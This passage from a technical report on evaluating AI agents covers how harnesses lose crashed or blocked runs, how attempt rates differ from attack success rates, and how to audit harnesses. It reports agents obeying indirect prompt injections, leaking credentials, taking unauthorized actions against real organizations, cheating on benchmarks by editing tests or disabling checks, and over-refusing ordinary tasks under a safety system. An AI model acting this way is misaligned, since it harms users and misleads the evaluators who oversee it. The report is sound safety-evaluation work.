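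Prime Intellect's more recent documentation for Verifiers distinguishes errors in the model, its tools and the infrastructure. Verifiers catches these errors, stores them with the run and ends the run, although a developer can let the agent see a tool error and try again. The saved result has an optional field for the error and a required one for the reward, so an evaluator must read both to tell a crash from an earned zero.

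### Inspect AI's settings

Inspect AI, the UK AI Security Institute's framework, is stricter by default. As of November 2026, it stops the whole evaluation as soon as one sample (a test item) has an error, and keeps the samples that have already finished. It retries samples only if the evaluator asks it to, but it retries failed requests to the model's server without limit, according to UK AISI's *inspect eval-retry*. Retrying a request is usually less of a problem than repeating a run because it doesn't change the agent's environment.

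The main settings for errors are these:

| Setting | Effect |
|---|---|
| `fail_on_error` | Stops at the first error by default. The evaluator can set a number or share of errors to tolerate, or turn it off. |
| `retry_on_error` | Repeats a sample after an error, once or a chosen number of times, and keeps the original errors. |
| `score_on_error` | Scores whatever the agent had done before the error, after any retries have failed. |

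If an evaluator sets `fail_on_error` to 0.1, Inspect AI tolerates errors in up to 10% of samples. The example with 100 crashes in 1,000 runs is exactly at that limit, so the evaluation would not fail. Inspect AI would leave the crashed samples unscored, show a warning, and report an unsafe rate of 2.0%.

The third setting is useful for safety tests because it can catch harm that happened before the crash. If the scorer finds an unsafe act in 30 of the 100 partial runs, the rate rises to 4.8%. However, the other 70 count as safe, even though the agent might have done something dangerous if the run had continued. The scorer also has to use an incomplete record, which may not contain any model output.

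Even Inspect AI's strict default of stopping an evaluation on an error can lead to selective retries. The `eval-retry` command reruns the failed samples and keeps the completed ones, so an evaluator who repeats it until nothing fails introduces the same selection as automatic retries. Inspect AI writes a new log each time instead of replacing the old one, so an evaluator who keeps and reads every log can still find the errors.

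A log's final status doesn't reliably show whether every sample finished. If an evaluator scores errors and turns off the failure threshold, the status is always "success". Inspect AI can recover a log after the program has died. By default, it marks the unfinished samples for another attempt. Because some agents hang every time, the evaluator can instead record those samples as errors and close the log, which can then also have the status "success".

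UK AISI's *Scoring Policy* shows how missing results affect an average. Of four samples, one is correct, one is wrong, one has a scoring error, and one receives an unreadable verdict from the grading model. If the evaluation continues after the error, the accuracy is 1 out of 2, or 50%. Inspect AI stores the number of scored and unscored samples with each score, in this case two scored and one unscored, and records the error separately with its sample.

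These counts can miss gaps when the evaluator tests each sample more than once. By default, Inspect AI averages only the attempts that have a score. If a sample has two attempts, and one is clean but the grader fails on the other, the sample gets a perfect score and the unscored count is zero. The original result remains in the log, but neither the average nor the count shows that one attempt has no score.

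Retries can also use up a run's time. UK AISI's *setting limits* distinguishes a time limit, which includes waiting, from a working limit, which excludes time spent waiting for the model's server and retrying failed requests. Using a working limit makes busy servers less likely to cause timeouts.

### An audit of 50 repositories

The broadest evidence on how harnesses handle errors comes from an audit that Masters and colleagues published in May 2026. They examined the code of 50 public repositories as it stood in April. Each repository had been changed within the past 12 months and produced a benchmark score, training metric or leaderboard rank that a paper might cite. Each also contained the code that combines individual results into that number.

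Instead of sampling at random, they chose repositories from five categories: software-engineering benchmarks and agents, reinforcement-learning frameworks, general evaluation tools, benchmarks for web, phone and research agents, and tool-use or multi-agent systems. They did not select for popularity, and the repositories ranged from about 150 to more than 40,000 GitHub stars. They excluded the agent platform OpenHands, for example, because its scoring code is in a separate repository.

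For each one, they looked for seven ways code can lose a failure. The right-hand column shows how each way could hide an unsafe run.

| Pattern in the code | Possible effect in a safety test |
|---|---|
| An error in the reward function becomes a reward of zero | The run counts as harmless |
| A filter removes groups of runs that all have the same reward | A group in which every run was unsafe disappears |
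| The harness saves a run only if it exits normally | A run that someone stops leaves no result |
| The average includes only runs that reach the scoring stage | Crashed runs leave the calculation |
| An error late in a run discards all of its earlier steps | An unsafe act on step 5 disappears after a crash on step 40 |
| An unreadable verdict from a grading model becomes a fixed score | The score may be the one for "no harm" |
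| Training data include only runs that the harness marked as correct | The harness's mistakes carry over to the next model |

They then gave each repository a severity score. OpenAI's simple-evals appears twice because two parts of it handle failures differently, so there are 51 entries.

| Severity | Entries | Summary in the paper | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 11 | Absorbs serious failures into the score | SWE-bench, Verifiers, FastChat |
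| 2 | 31 | Drops failures with no visible count | TRL, WebArena, aider |
| 1 | 9 | Logs failures, but not beside the score | Inspect AI, HELM, OSWorld |
| 0 | 0 | Reports failures beside the score | none |

When a task raises an error in WebArena, a benchmark for agents that use websites, the harness logs the error and moves on. It averages only the recorded scores, so the crashed task doesn't count toward the result. SWE-agent, a software agent, deletes the submission of a run that exits early, and the grading server never receives it.

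The audit also traces how a single fault would affect different harnesses. If a container times out during the final tests of a SWE-bench task, the official harness counts a failure, Verifiers may retry and record a success, and SWE-agent leaves the task out. The same agent could therefore get three different scores.

The summary labels don't always describe what the code does with a failure, because the severity score measures how badly the failure can distort the published number. FastChat is in the "absorbs" group, but it drops results. It gives an unreadable verdict a score of −1 and removes those scores before averaging. The coding assistant aider is in the "drops" group, but it counts a crashed run as a failed one. The totals of 11 and 31 are therefore poor estimates of how many harnesses score crashes as zero and how many drop them. The finding that no harness reported failures beside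 the headline score doesn't depend on these labels.

The sample wasn't random, and Masters and colleagues say it doesn't show how common the problem is across all public agent releases. Reading code shows how a harness handles errors, but not how often they occur. A harness with poor error handling may still give accurate results if almost nothing fails. Most of the repositories measure ability or train models rather than test safety, so the audit doesn't show how many unsafe runs are missing from published safety tests. The researchers designed the audit to support their proposal for publishing run records, though readers can check each finding against the exact version of the code that was audited.

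Some of the software may have changed since April. Inspect AI's severity score of 1, for instance, applies when the evaluator turns off the strict default. In that case, the audited version excluded errors without counting them by category. The current documentation describes counts of scored and unscored samples, but errors are still in the records of individual samples.

### The case for fault tolerance

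A large evaluation that takes several days might never finish if it stopped for every fault. If 1,000 machines each have a 0.1% chance of failing in a given hour, there is a 63% chance that at least one will fail in that hour. Many developers also rent cheap machines that the cloud provider can take back at any time. Ray lists losing machines this way among the failures that RLlib is meant to handle, along with network outages.

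When the provider takes back a machine, repeating the run is usually fine, because the interruption has nothing to do with the agent's behavior. Long runs are an exception because they are more likely to be interrupted. If a machine has a 1% chance of being taken back each hour, a 24-hour run has a 21% chance of being interrupted. If the harness drops interrupted runs, it loses a larger share of the long ones, which are the only runs that can reveal a danger that appears late.

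A fault-tolerant harness can restart the environment after a crash and still save the error, the number of attempts and everything the agent did before the crash. These records take little space, and they are usually the only way to find out whether the agent caused the problem. Inspect Evals' *Best Practices for Evaluations*, guidance for people who write tests for Inspect AI, says that "[f]ailing fast is better than silently running broken code" and recommends letting errors stop the program unless there is a clear reason to handle them.

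A harness that keeps running after failures can at least count them. The evaluation tool in NVIDIA's *Scoring* writes a separate file with the number and rate of failures in each category, such as infrastructure errors, timeouts and empty responses. An example file lists 12 failures, or 6% of the total. Five of them are refusals, which the tool detects from phrases like "I cannot". Counting refusals as failures suits capability tests better than safety tests. In a safety test, refusing could be the right behavior, so the evaluator would need to separate refusals from crashes before calculating how many results are missing.

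## Safe, blocked or merely incapable: what a harmless outcome shows

Even a run that finishes normally, with a complete record and no harm, may reveal little about the agent. Suppose an evaluator asks an email agent to summarize the morning's messages, and one of them contains a planted instruction to send the customer list to an outside address. Hiding an attacker's instruction in material the agent has to process is called *indirect prompt injection*.

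If the list doesn't go out, there are five possible reasons. The agent may have refused to send it or never opened the message. It may have tried to send the list and failed, for example by attaching the wrong file. A permission check may have blocked the attempt, or the run may have reached its step limit while the agent was still trying.

Only a refusal is direct evidence that the agent is disposed to avoid the harm. A run in which the agent never opened the message is no evidence either way, and in the other three cases the agent was trying to do what the attacker wanted. Here are 100 invented runs:

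| How the run ended | Runs |
|---|---|
| The agent refused | 10 |
| It never opened the message | 20 |
| It tried and failed | 30 |
| It tried and a permission check blocked it | 25 |
| It ran out of steps while trying | 10 |
| It sent the list | 5 |

The *attack success rate*, the share of runs in which the harmful outcome occurs, is 5%. The *attempt rate*, the share in which the agent tries to cause that outcome, is 70%. The agent read the message in 80 runs and tried in 87.5% of those.

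The attack success rate is the product of four probabilities:

P(success) = P(meets the hazard) × P(tries, if it meets it) × P(no block, if it tries) × P(finishes, if nothing blocks it)

In the example, this is 80/100 × 70/80 × 45/70 × 5/45 = 5/100. Only the second factor, 70/80, describes the agent's disposition. A very capable agent that always meets the hazard, is never blocked and always finishes what it starts would also have an attack success rate of 5% if it tried in 5 of 100 runs.

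### Attempts and successes in RedTeamCUA

*RedTeamCUA* (Liao, Jones and colleagues, 2025) measured both rates for agents that operate a desktop computer. It combined nine ordinary tasks, such as installing software, with 24 attacker goals, such as deleting a system folder or leaking a file. Variations in wording brought the total to 864 examples. The injected instruction was in a forum post, a chat message or a shared file, and the agent started there, so it couldn't miss the instruction by failing to navigate to it.

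A script checked whether the harm had occurred, and GPT-4o read the record and judged whether the agent had tried to cause it. These are some of the results, all for models from 2024 and 2025:

| Agent | Attempt rate | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.45% | 66.19% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, computer-use version | 74.43% | 31.21% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, computer-use version | 64.39% | 42.93% |
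| OpenAI's Operator, every check approved | 47.84% | 30.89% |
| OpenAI's Operator, with its checks | 14.06% | 7.57% |

The two measures rank the Claude models in opposite orders. Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried less often than its predecessor but succeeded more often.

The gap was widest for data theft, which took several steps. No agent completed a theft on the forum or the file-sharing site, although GPT-4o tried in 88% of the forum examples. An evaluator who looked only at outcomes would have concluded that files on the forum were safe from GPT-4o.

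Operator asks the user to confirm critical actions and stops when it detects an injection. These checks lowered its attempt rate as well as its success rate, presumably because they often stopped a run before the agent began the harmful part. So an attempt rate measured with such checks in place, like a success rate, can understate what the agent would do without them.

Liao and colleagues then took 50 of the most effective attacks, let the agents start from the beginning of each task, and sorted the outcomes by hand.

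| Outcome | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude Opus 4.6 | Operator with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never reached the injection | 15 | 0 | 4 |
| Ignored it | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| Detected it | 0 | 25 | 0 |
| Stopped at a check | 0 | 0 | 33 |
| Tried and failed | 7 | 0 | 2 |
| Attack succeeded | 25 | 25 | 5 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.6 both have an attack success rate of 50%, but in most of its harmless runs, Claude 3.7 Sonnet never reached the injection. Claude Opus 4.6 reached it in every run, and in all 25 of its harmless runs it recognized the attack and continued with the user's task.

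The "ignored" runs are harder to interpret, because an agent that reads an instruction and carries on without comment may have silently rejected it or may not have paid attention to it.

### What counts as a refusal

Ding and colleagues also report an attempt rate for OS-BLIND, their test of harmless requests that lead to harm, but they define it differently. A task counts as attempted if, in at least one of three runs, the agent goes ahead without explicitly refusing. Getting stuck or making an execution error doesn't count as refusing.

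This rule prevents a model's incompetence from being counted as caution. For example, OpenCUA-72B caused harm slightly less often than a smaller model in the same family on tasks involving system sabotage and code injection. Ding and colleagues attribute the difference to hallucinations over several steps, which earn the model no credit under the rule.

But the rule also counts every run without a refusal as an attempt, including runs in which the agent never met the hazard. The invented agent above would then have an attempt rate of 90% instead of 70%.

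Counting the worst of three runs raises the rate further. If an agent goes ahead in 30% of runs, independently each time, it has a 66% chance of doing so at least once in three. All the open-source agents that Ding and colleagues tested on their own had an attempt rate of 100%. This means only that none of them refused the same task in all three runs.

An attempt also doesn't show that the agent knew it was doing harm. On the code-injection tasks, both Claude models ran the setup scripts without reading them first. The harm is the same whether or not the agent knew, but a developer would fix this failure by teaching the agent to inspect scripts rather than to refuse.

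Refusals can also be misleading if the agent refuses almost everything. MirrorGuard, a safety system that monitors and rewrites an agent's reasoning, reduced the attack success rate of one small model from 100% to 24% on 50 OS-BLIND tasks. It also made that model refuse 17 of 36 ordinary desktop tasks. Some of the improvement therefore came from general reluctance. An evaluator can detect this only by including harmless tasks in the test.

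### Runs that never met the hazard

Phone agents in *MobileWorldSafety* didn't start at the injection, so many runs never reached it. The benchmark has 142 tasks and five labels. *Executed* and *Partial* mean that the agent carried out all or part of the attack. *Defended* means that it resisted and finished the user's task, and *Stalled* that it resisted but didn't finish. *Run Failed* means that it never reached the injection, and these runs don't count toward the attack success rate:

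attack success rate = (Executed + Partial) / (all runs − Run Failed)

This "success" rate counts partial attacks, so it includes some attempts that would fail a strict test of outcomes. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, they make up 17 of 57.

Excluding the failed runs raises the measured attack rate substantially for weak agents. MAI-UI-8B, a small model specialized in operating screens, failed to reach the injection in 53 tasks and carried out the attack in 36 of the other 89. Its attack rate is 40.4%, but it would be 25.4% if the failed runs counted as safe.

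However, the tasks in which a weak agent reaches the injection may not be typical. The last column below gives the possible range over all 142 tasks, calculated the same way as for crashed runs.

| Agent | Attacks | Runs that reached the injection | Attack success rate | Possible range over all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87 | 130 | 66.9% | 61.3% to 69.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57 | 120 | 47.5% | 40.1% to 55.6% |
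| MAI-UI-8B | 36 | 89 | 40.4% | 25.4% to 62.7% |

MAI-UI-8B has the lowest measured rate of the six agents tested and Gemini 3 Pro has the highest, but these counts don't rule out that the two are equally vulnerable.

Labeling stalled runs separately also shows how a defense works. Adding a safety instruction to the prompt of Qwen3.5, an open-weight model, reduced the number of attacks from 64 to 47. Stalled runs rose from 2 to 20, while runs in which the agent resisted and finished the task rose only from 58 to 60. The instruction made the agent give up more often but hardly helped it do the user's task safely.

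### Failed runs with a violation in them

*LPS-BENCH* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on long tasks with simulated tools. A language model labels each run safe, unsafe or `execution_failed`. The safe rate is the share of safe runs among those labeled safe or unsafe, so it usually excludes technical failures. But if the agent broke a safety rule before the failure, the run counts as unsafe.

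This treats crashes more cautiously than dropping them all. It may slightly overestimate the unsafe rate, because it counts failed runs with a violation and excludes those without one. In a safety test, overestimating that rate is better than underestimating it.

The model evaluates every step, not just the outcome. If a user asks an agent to book tickets with "the card we used last time" and several cards are saved, an agent that guesses is unsafe even if it guesses correctly. When the user is malicious, a run is safe only if the agent recognizes the intent and refuses or stops before doing anything harmful, so a run in which the agent merely gets lost isn't labeled safe.

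Judging the steps Claude Sonnet 4.5 took revealed failures, although it resisted attacks well. It was safe in about 96% of the runs with a malicious user, but in only 6% of the runs that tested whether it would act on unfounded assumptions about an ordinary request.

### Refusing in words while calling the tool

An agent can also do something and then refuse to do it in its written answer. In the reanalysis of GAP mentioned at the start of this report, Masters and colleagues found forbidden tool calls in 1,002 (20.6%) of the 4,855 runs with a text response labeled safe. In 997 of those 1,002 runs, the agent visibly refused the request.

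Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) designed the benchmark in *Mind the GAP* to measure the mismatch between an agent's written refusals and its tool calls. They call this mismatch GAP and made it their headline result. They labeled the text and the tool calls separately, and treated the tool calls as the main measure of safety. It is therefore wrong to present the mismatch as a new analysis of a benchmark that reports written refusals. It is also wrong to say that the benchmark certified a run as safe when the agent refused in writing but made the tool call anyway, because it certified only the text.

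The count is consistent with the rates that Cartagena and Teixeira give for each model and prompt, which add up to roughly 1,000 such runs. But the rates behind the pooled percentage vary widely by model and prompt. When the prompt encouraged tool use, 79.3% of GPT-5.2's written refusals came with a forbidden call, compared with 7.2% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's. With a prompt that stressed safety, Claude's figure was 1.0%.

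Cartagena and Teixeira's description of the refusal and the forbidden call as simultaneous isn't always accurate, because they score the agent's final message, which comes after all its tool calls. A model might look up a patient's records and then decline to pass them on because of what they contain. If the test software blocked the call, a final "I cannot" might only refer to the block. In both cases the agent still requested data it wasn't supposed to access, but it wasn't necessarily saying one thing while doing another.

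A run without a forbidden call isn't always a refusal either. When the prompt encouraged DeepSeek V3.2 to use tools, the share of its runs without a forbidden call rose from 21% to 50%. This happened because the model was making fewer calls of any kind, not because it had become better at recognizing forbidden requests. The share of runs with no calls at all rose from 7% to 35%.

Cartagena and Teixeira explain much of Claude's advantage in the same way, noting that it made no tool calls in 74% of its runs under the neutral prompt. Among runs with at least one call, all six models had similarly low safe rates, between 11% and 24%. This comparison is probably unfair to Claude because it leaves out an agent's best refusals, the immediate ones made without any tool calls. Their figures for the tool-encouraging prompt imply that Claude refused in writing and made no forbidden call in about half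 of all its runs.

### Blocked attempts

GAP includes runs in which the software blocks forbidden calls, but it scores each call before the block takes effect. Under the neutral prompt, blocking reduced the share of runs that leaked personal data by 6 to 31 percentage points, depending on the model. Blocking had no detectable effect on how many runs contained an attempted forbidden call.

The experiment's design made the second result almost inevitable. The models learned of the block only when a call failed, and by then the run already counted as an attempt. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether an agent that expects a block would try less often.

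One of Claude's runs suggests that expecting a block could even make an agent less careful. Claude recognized an attempt to manipulate it and wrote that it should follow proper security practices. It then decided to "let the access controls handle whether the user has permission" and requested four secret credentials. The software blocked the requests, but they would have succeeded in a run without the block.

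Alibaba's *RecreationWorld* (2026) also counts failed and blocked attempts, along with successful ones. Its agents have to rebuild an application by watching a working copy, without access to the source code or the internet. The paper counts every operation directed at outside networks, protected files, the installed application's program files or higher system privileges. GLM-5.3 had the highest average in all four categories. GPT-6 Astra came second for network attempts but last for protected files, a difference that a single total would have hidden.

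These are averages per run, and repeated operations count separately. The average is 5 whether every run contains 5 attempts or one run in 100 contains 500 and the others contain none. An evaluator who wants to know how common the behavior is also needs the share of runs with at least one attempt.

Trying an attack with a script first makes it easier to tell whether an agent refused or was blocked. *The Agent in the Middle* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used this method to test whether an attacker could exploit 44 known website flaws by giving instructions to an AI agent. The agents had a fixed set of tools for using each site, and a script with the same tools could exploit 40 of the flaws. The other four attacks needed an operation or input that the tools didn't provide, so an agent's failure on those wouldn't show whether it was willing to carry them out.

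They then tested three commercial agents in their October 2026 releases, with up to five attempts at each request.

| Agent | Flaws exploited, of 44 | Ordinary task attempts completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 40 | 82% |
| Codex | 40 | 83% |
| Grok Build | 38 | 76% |

Grok Build looks slightly safer, but it lost neither of its two cases by refusing. It made malformed tool calls or abandoned the work, and similar errors affected its ordinary tasks. Doubling its limits on tool calls, tokens and time recovered one of the two cases. Two cases are too few to rank the agents, but the records show that these failures, not selective refusal, caused the difference.

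A more restrictive set of tools reduced the number of flaws that Claude Code could exploit from 40 to 17. The tools stopped 24 of the 27 attacks that failed. They also supported fewer ordinary tasks, 23 of 50 instead of 42.

### When only the outcome matters

One could object that attempts don't matter if they cause no harm. A user whose customer list stays private has no obvious reason to care whether the agent refused to send it or tried to send it and attached the wrong file.

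As with a safety filter that ships with the product, this is reasonable if the system and the hazards it meets stay the same as in the test. But an attacker may be able to try repeatedly, even if the system doesn't change. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds is 64%.

The objection becomes weaker when part of the system changes. In the invented table, removing the permission check could raise the attack success rate from 5% to as much as 30%. If the agent also became capable enough to open every message and finish everything it tried, and its disposition stayed the same, the rate would be 87.5%. An evaluator who knew only the original 5% couldn't have predicted either increase.

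The tests by Liao and colleagues show something similar in real models. On their 50 selected attacks, the success rate was 50% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 48% for Claude Opus 4, which often got lost or failed partway. It rose to 83% for Claude Opus 4.5, which rarely did, then fell to 50% for Claude Opus 4.6 because that model detected half of the attacks. Chen and colleagues also found that models that follow instructions better are generally safer. A more capable model is more likely to succeed at what it attempts, but it may also recognize more attacks and try less often.

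### Overcounted attempts

Measured attempt rates may also be too high. A script can check whether a file is gone, but deciding whether an agent tried to delete it often requires another language model to interpret the record. That model might misclassify an agent as obeying an injected instruction when the agent is only quoting it or opening a suspicious page to inspect it.

A rule can also overcount. Cartagena and Teixeira tested their fixed rules for identifying forbidden tool calls on 3,887 runs with legitimate requests. The rules flagged 3.8% of these runs overall and 14.2% of DeepSeek's. In one flagged run, DeepSeek had to check a single setting but also requested the complete configuration, including its secrets. That was careless and might be worth reporting, but the model wasn't trying to steal anything. *RecreationWorld* likewise warns that its counts don't establish malicious intent.

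The effect of false alarms depends on how common attempts are. If the true attempt rate is a, the judge catches a share s of real attempts, and it wrongly flags a share f of the other runs, the measured rate is

a × s + (1 − a) × f

Suppose the judge catches every attempt and f is 3.8%. A true attempt rate of 70% would then be measured as about 71%, but a true rate of 1% would be measured as about 4.8%, and roughly four out of five counted attempts would be false alarms. Overcounting therefore can't explain the very high attempt rates in these benchmarks, but it could make a careful agent look several times worse than it is.

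Researchers can estimate these errors by having people label some of the same runs. For LPS-BENCH, two people labeled 216 runs without seeing the model's verdicts. They agreed on 210, and the model gave the same label on 202 of those. In MobileWorldSafety, the judging model agreed with people in 92.1% of 76 ambiguous cases, the ones it is most likely to get wrong. OS-BLIND measured agreement on whether harm had occurred. The score was 0.945 for one agent and 0.864 for another, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Those scores support its attack success rates, but they don't show how reliably anyone can identify an attempt.

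## How to test a harness and what to report about it

Comparing a judge's labels with people's labels tests only the judge. To test the rest of the harness, an evaluator can find where it intervenes, change those interventions and see whether the results change.

Suppose a company has tested an agent that maintains its servers. The harness recorded that the agent deleted or leaked customer records in 6 of 500 runs, or 1.2%. The company wants to know how much harm the harness left out of that figure.

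### List every intervention

The simplest way to start is to follow one action through the code, from the agent's output to the published score, and write down every place where something can change, stop, repeat or disappear. Searching the code for words like "clip", "timeout", "retry", "reset" and "except" (Python's keyword for handling errors) will find many of these places. Others are outside the harness's own code, in library defaults, container settings or filters on the model's server.

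Evaluators discover some settings only when they compare results. Anthropic noticed that its memory limits were too strict when its Terminal-Bench scores didn't match the official leaderboard. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, ran the repair tasks in SWE-bench Verified with internet access. According to CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, it didn't know that other evaluators ran the tasks offline until it read their transcripts.

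### Log and count

Each time it intervenes, the harness should save the run, the step, and the value before and after. The evaluator can then report how often each type of intervention occurred, in how many runs, and how large the biggest change was. In the server example, the permission check blocked 210 commands across 70 runs, so 14% of runs included at least one blocked command. If all 210 had come from one run, the agent would probably have been stuck repeating itself.

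An intervention that never fired usually doesn't need further testing, because it can't have changed any run directly. But an agent may behave differently if it knows about a limit or has trained under it. In the gridworld experiments, for example, the evolution strategy learned to pass its supervisor's check almost every time. A count of zero may also mean the counter is broken.

### Loosen each intervention

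The evaluator can now rerun the test with interventions loosened or removed. Seven interventions that can each be on or off give 128 combinations, so a reasonable compromise is to change each one alone and then all of them together. The combined test is useful because one intervention can hide another's effect. If the agent always runs out of turns before it finds the customer records, removing only the permission check will make no difference.

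Some differences between reruns will be due to chance. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified with three models and two scaffolds. With one run per task, the score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they used. An evaluator would need about 1,000 runs per setting to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the harm rate from 1.2% to 3%. Roughly 80 runs per setting would be enough to detect a rise from 1.2% to 12%.

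Bjarnason and colleagues also found that runs of the same task diverge early, often within the first few percent of their text, so a rerun from the beginning may never reach the point where the intervention occurred. Saving the state just before that point and continuing from there without the intervention is more efficient. In the server example, the evaluator restores each of the 70 runs to its first blocked command and allows the command. The agent then deletes or leaks customer records in 41 of them.

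Other changes don't require a rerun. Terminal-Bench's version numbers now show whether a change requires one. Terminal-Bench says evaluators have to run the agents again after a change to the tasks, tools or computing resources, but can regrade the stored runs after a change to the grader. An evaluator who has kept complete records can likewise test any intervention in the scoring stage without rerunning the agents.

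### Limits that have to stay

Loosening a limit can cause real harm. In July 2026, AISI gave agents internet access in a hacking test because a real attacker would have it. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *UK AI Tests Trigger Real-World Cyber Actions* reports that agents took unauthorized actions against real people and organizations in 10 of 122 runs. AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it then tightened its controls on internet access, started monitoring runs in real time and reconsidered its test design. It resumed most of its evaluations around the start of October.

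That same month, US agencies led by CISA and the NSA published voluntary guidance on securing test sandboxes (Johnson, 2026, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*).

An evaluator should therefore decide which limits keep the agent contained before removing any others. In the server example, the evaluator can remove the permission check if the customer records are fake and the container has no connection to the outside world. The network block has to stay, but the harness can log every connection the agent tries to make, or redirect it to a simulated server.

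A torque of 7 could strip the gears of a robot joint built for 1. The evaluator can remove the torque limit in simulation. On the real robot, the evaluator can leave the limit on and log the requested torque. When a person takes control of a self-driving car, a simulation like Waymo's can estimate what would have happened if they hadn't.

### Extend limits until no run reaches them

An evaluator who follows the earlier advice to raise a limit until results stop changing can easily stop too soon. In Anthropic's experiment with computing resources, success rates didn't clearly improve until the limit was more than three times the specification. An evaluator who had doubled the resources and seen no change might have concluded that the limit didn't matter.

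It helps to count how many runs still reach the limit. In the server example, 60 runs reach the 100-turn limit. When the evaluator lets them continue to 400 turns, 4 do harm and 9 others are still going. By 1,600 turns, one of those 9 has also done harm and all the runs have stopped, so raising the limit further can't change their results.

Anthropic recommends guaranteeing each task a certain amount of memory and stopping the container only at a higher limit, set so that scores at the two levels differ only by chance. This makes scores more stable, but it doesn't show what an agent could do with far more memory. A test of dangerous capabilities should include some runs without the limit.

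### Save the final state before grading

Saving the state after grading may be too late, because grading can change it. SWE-bench Verified restores the original test files before it grades a solution, so an agent gains nothing by rewriting them. CAISI found that all five models in its SWE-bench records had edited test files on at least one task, always without success. Restoring the files is sensible, but the score is then the same whether or not the agent tampered with them. A copy saved before the restoration would show the edits.

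These copies don't have to take up much space. If each of 500 runs starts from the same 5-gigabyte image and changes 50 megabytes of it, saving only the changes takes 25 gigabytes instead of 2.5 terabytes. The harness should also save any messages the agent sent, because they may leave no trace in the container.

### Plant unsafe behavior and faults

To check that the harness reports harm when it occurs, the evaluator can replace the agent with a script that does something harmful at a known point. Here are some scripts for the server example:

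| What the script does | What the harness should report |
|---|---|
| Requests a deletion that the permission check blocks | An attempt without harm |
| Deletes records, then crashes the container | Harm and a crash |
| Waits until turn 101 to delete records | A run that the turn limit stopped |
| Leaks a file, then writes a refusal | Harm |
| Deletes records, then restores them | Harm that the agent reversed |
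| Does nothing | No evidence of safe or unsafe behavior |
| Completes the task safely | A safe run |

The last script matters because a harness that flagged every run would pass all the tests for harm. For a robot, the evaluator could plant a policy that always requests a torque of 7, or a 5,000-newton collision that lasts only one physics step. It also helps to break parts of the harness on purpose, for example by making the grader raise an error, and check that the failure appears next to the score.

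If the harness reports all 20 planted acts, its detection rate could still be as low as 86%, because a harness with that rate would report all 20 about 5% of the time. Its detection rate for real agents is probably lower than the test suggests, since a script usually does harm more openly than an agent would.

Another method is to give agents tasks they can complete only by cheating. A team from Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic altered well-known benchmarks in this way. According to CAISI's *Background*, some leading models cheated in most cases, and more capable models generally cheated more often. Vaid's programming problems with a faulty test, described earlier, work the same way. An evaluator who gets no reports of cheating on such tasks should check the transcripts before concluding that the agent is honest.

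### Read the transcripts

Reading transcripts can also uncover problems that nobody thought to plant. CAISI searched its old transcripts for cheating, which Hamin and Edelman define as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the evaluator implemented it. This definition depends on the evaluator's intent, so it includes agents that didn't know they were breaking a rule.

In CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025), three AI models read each transcript along with its score, the intended solution, and a list of known ways to cheat on that benchmark. Each model flagged anything suspicious, pointed to the relevant messages, and rated its confidence from 1 to 10. CAISI counted cases with an average confidence of at least 5, and people checked every case in which the cheating succeeded.

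| Benchmark | How agents cheated | Runs solved by cheating, at least |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking puzzles) | Found solutions online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Looked up a newer version of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks or wrote code just for the tests | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, CAISI's version (known software flaws) | Crashed the server without using the intended flaw | 4.8% |

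These averages combine models with different rates. The SWE-bench transcripts cover five models with 498 tasks each. All five cases in the third row came from OpenAI's o4-mini, or 1.0% of its runs, and both cases in the second row came from o3.

Failed attempts were much more common. All 14 models in one of CAISI's analyses tried to guess the answer to at least one Cybench puzzle without solving it, and none succeeded. The Cybench score doesn't show this, because a wrong guess counts the same as a failed attempt to solve the puzzle.

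CAISI has since moved its coding tests offline and restricted internet access in its hacking tests. It also rewrote unclear rules, which reduced false alarms from its reviewers. These changes should make the scores fairer, but they leave fewer chances to see an agent cheat. CAISI plans to keep monitoring attempts to use the internet, which would preserve some evidence of cheating.

When violations are rare, CAISI suggests that evaluators can find the runs that contain them by hand and discard those runs. That is reasonable when measuring ability, but in a safety test it would remove the misconduct from the results. Evaluators who want to measure misconduct should keep those runs and count the violations separately.

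### How much AI reviewers miss

CAISI warns that its reviewers may have missed some cheating. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) measures how often this kind of review misses a problem. It uses two models to look for four kinds of flaw and compares the results with human labels. The table shows the percentage of flawed transcripts that each model caught.

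| Flaw | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | At least one of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent could find the answer | 70% | 42% | 75% |
| The required answer format was unclear | 25% | 45% | 61% |
| The agent could guess the answer | 93% | 44% | 93% |
| A tool or the environment was broken | 74% | 17% | 78% |

Counting a flag from either model catches the most flaws, but it also flags 13% to 20% of the transcripts without flaws. The published figures imply that only about one in seven flags for broken tools, the category closest to a harness fault, was correct. Mohl and colleagues suggest that this is because commands often fail for ordinary reasons, and the reviewer may not know which failures the benchmark's designers intended.

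The number of transcripts an evaluator has to review depends on how many violations the reviewer misses. If a share p of runs contain a violation and the reviewer catches a share s of those, the chance of finding none in n transcripts is

(1 − p × s)ⁿ

To rule out a violation rate of 5% with 95% confidence, the evaluator needs about 75 clean transcripts if people catch 80% of violations, and about 120 if an AI reviewer catches 50%. These numbers match the minimums Mohl and colleagues recommend. Ruling out a rate of 0.1% with the same AI reviewer would take about 6,000 clean transcripts.

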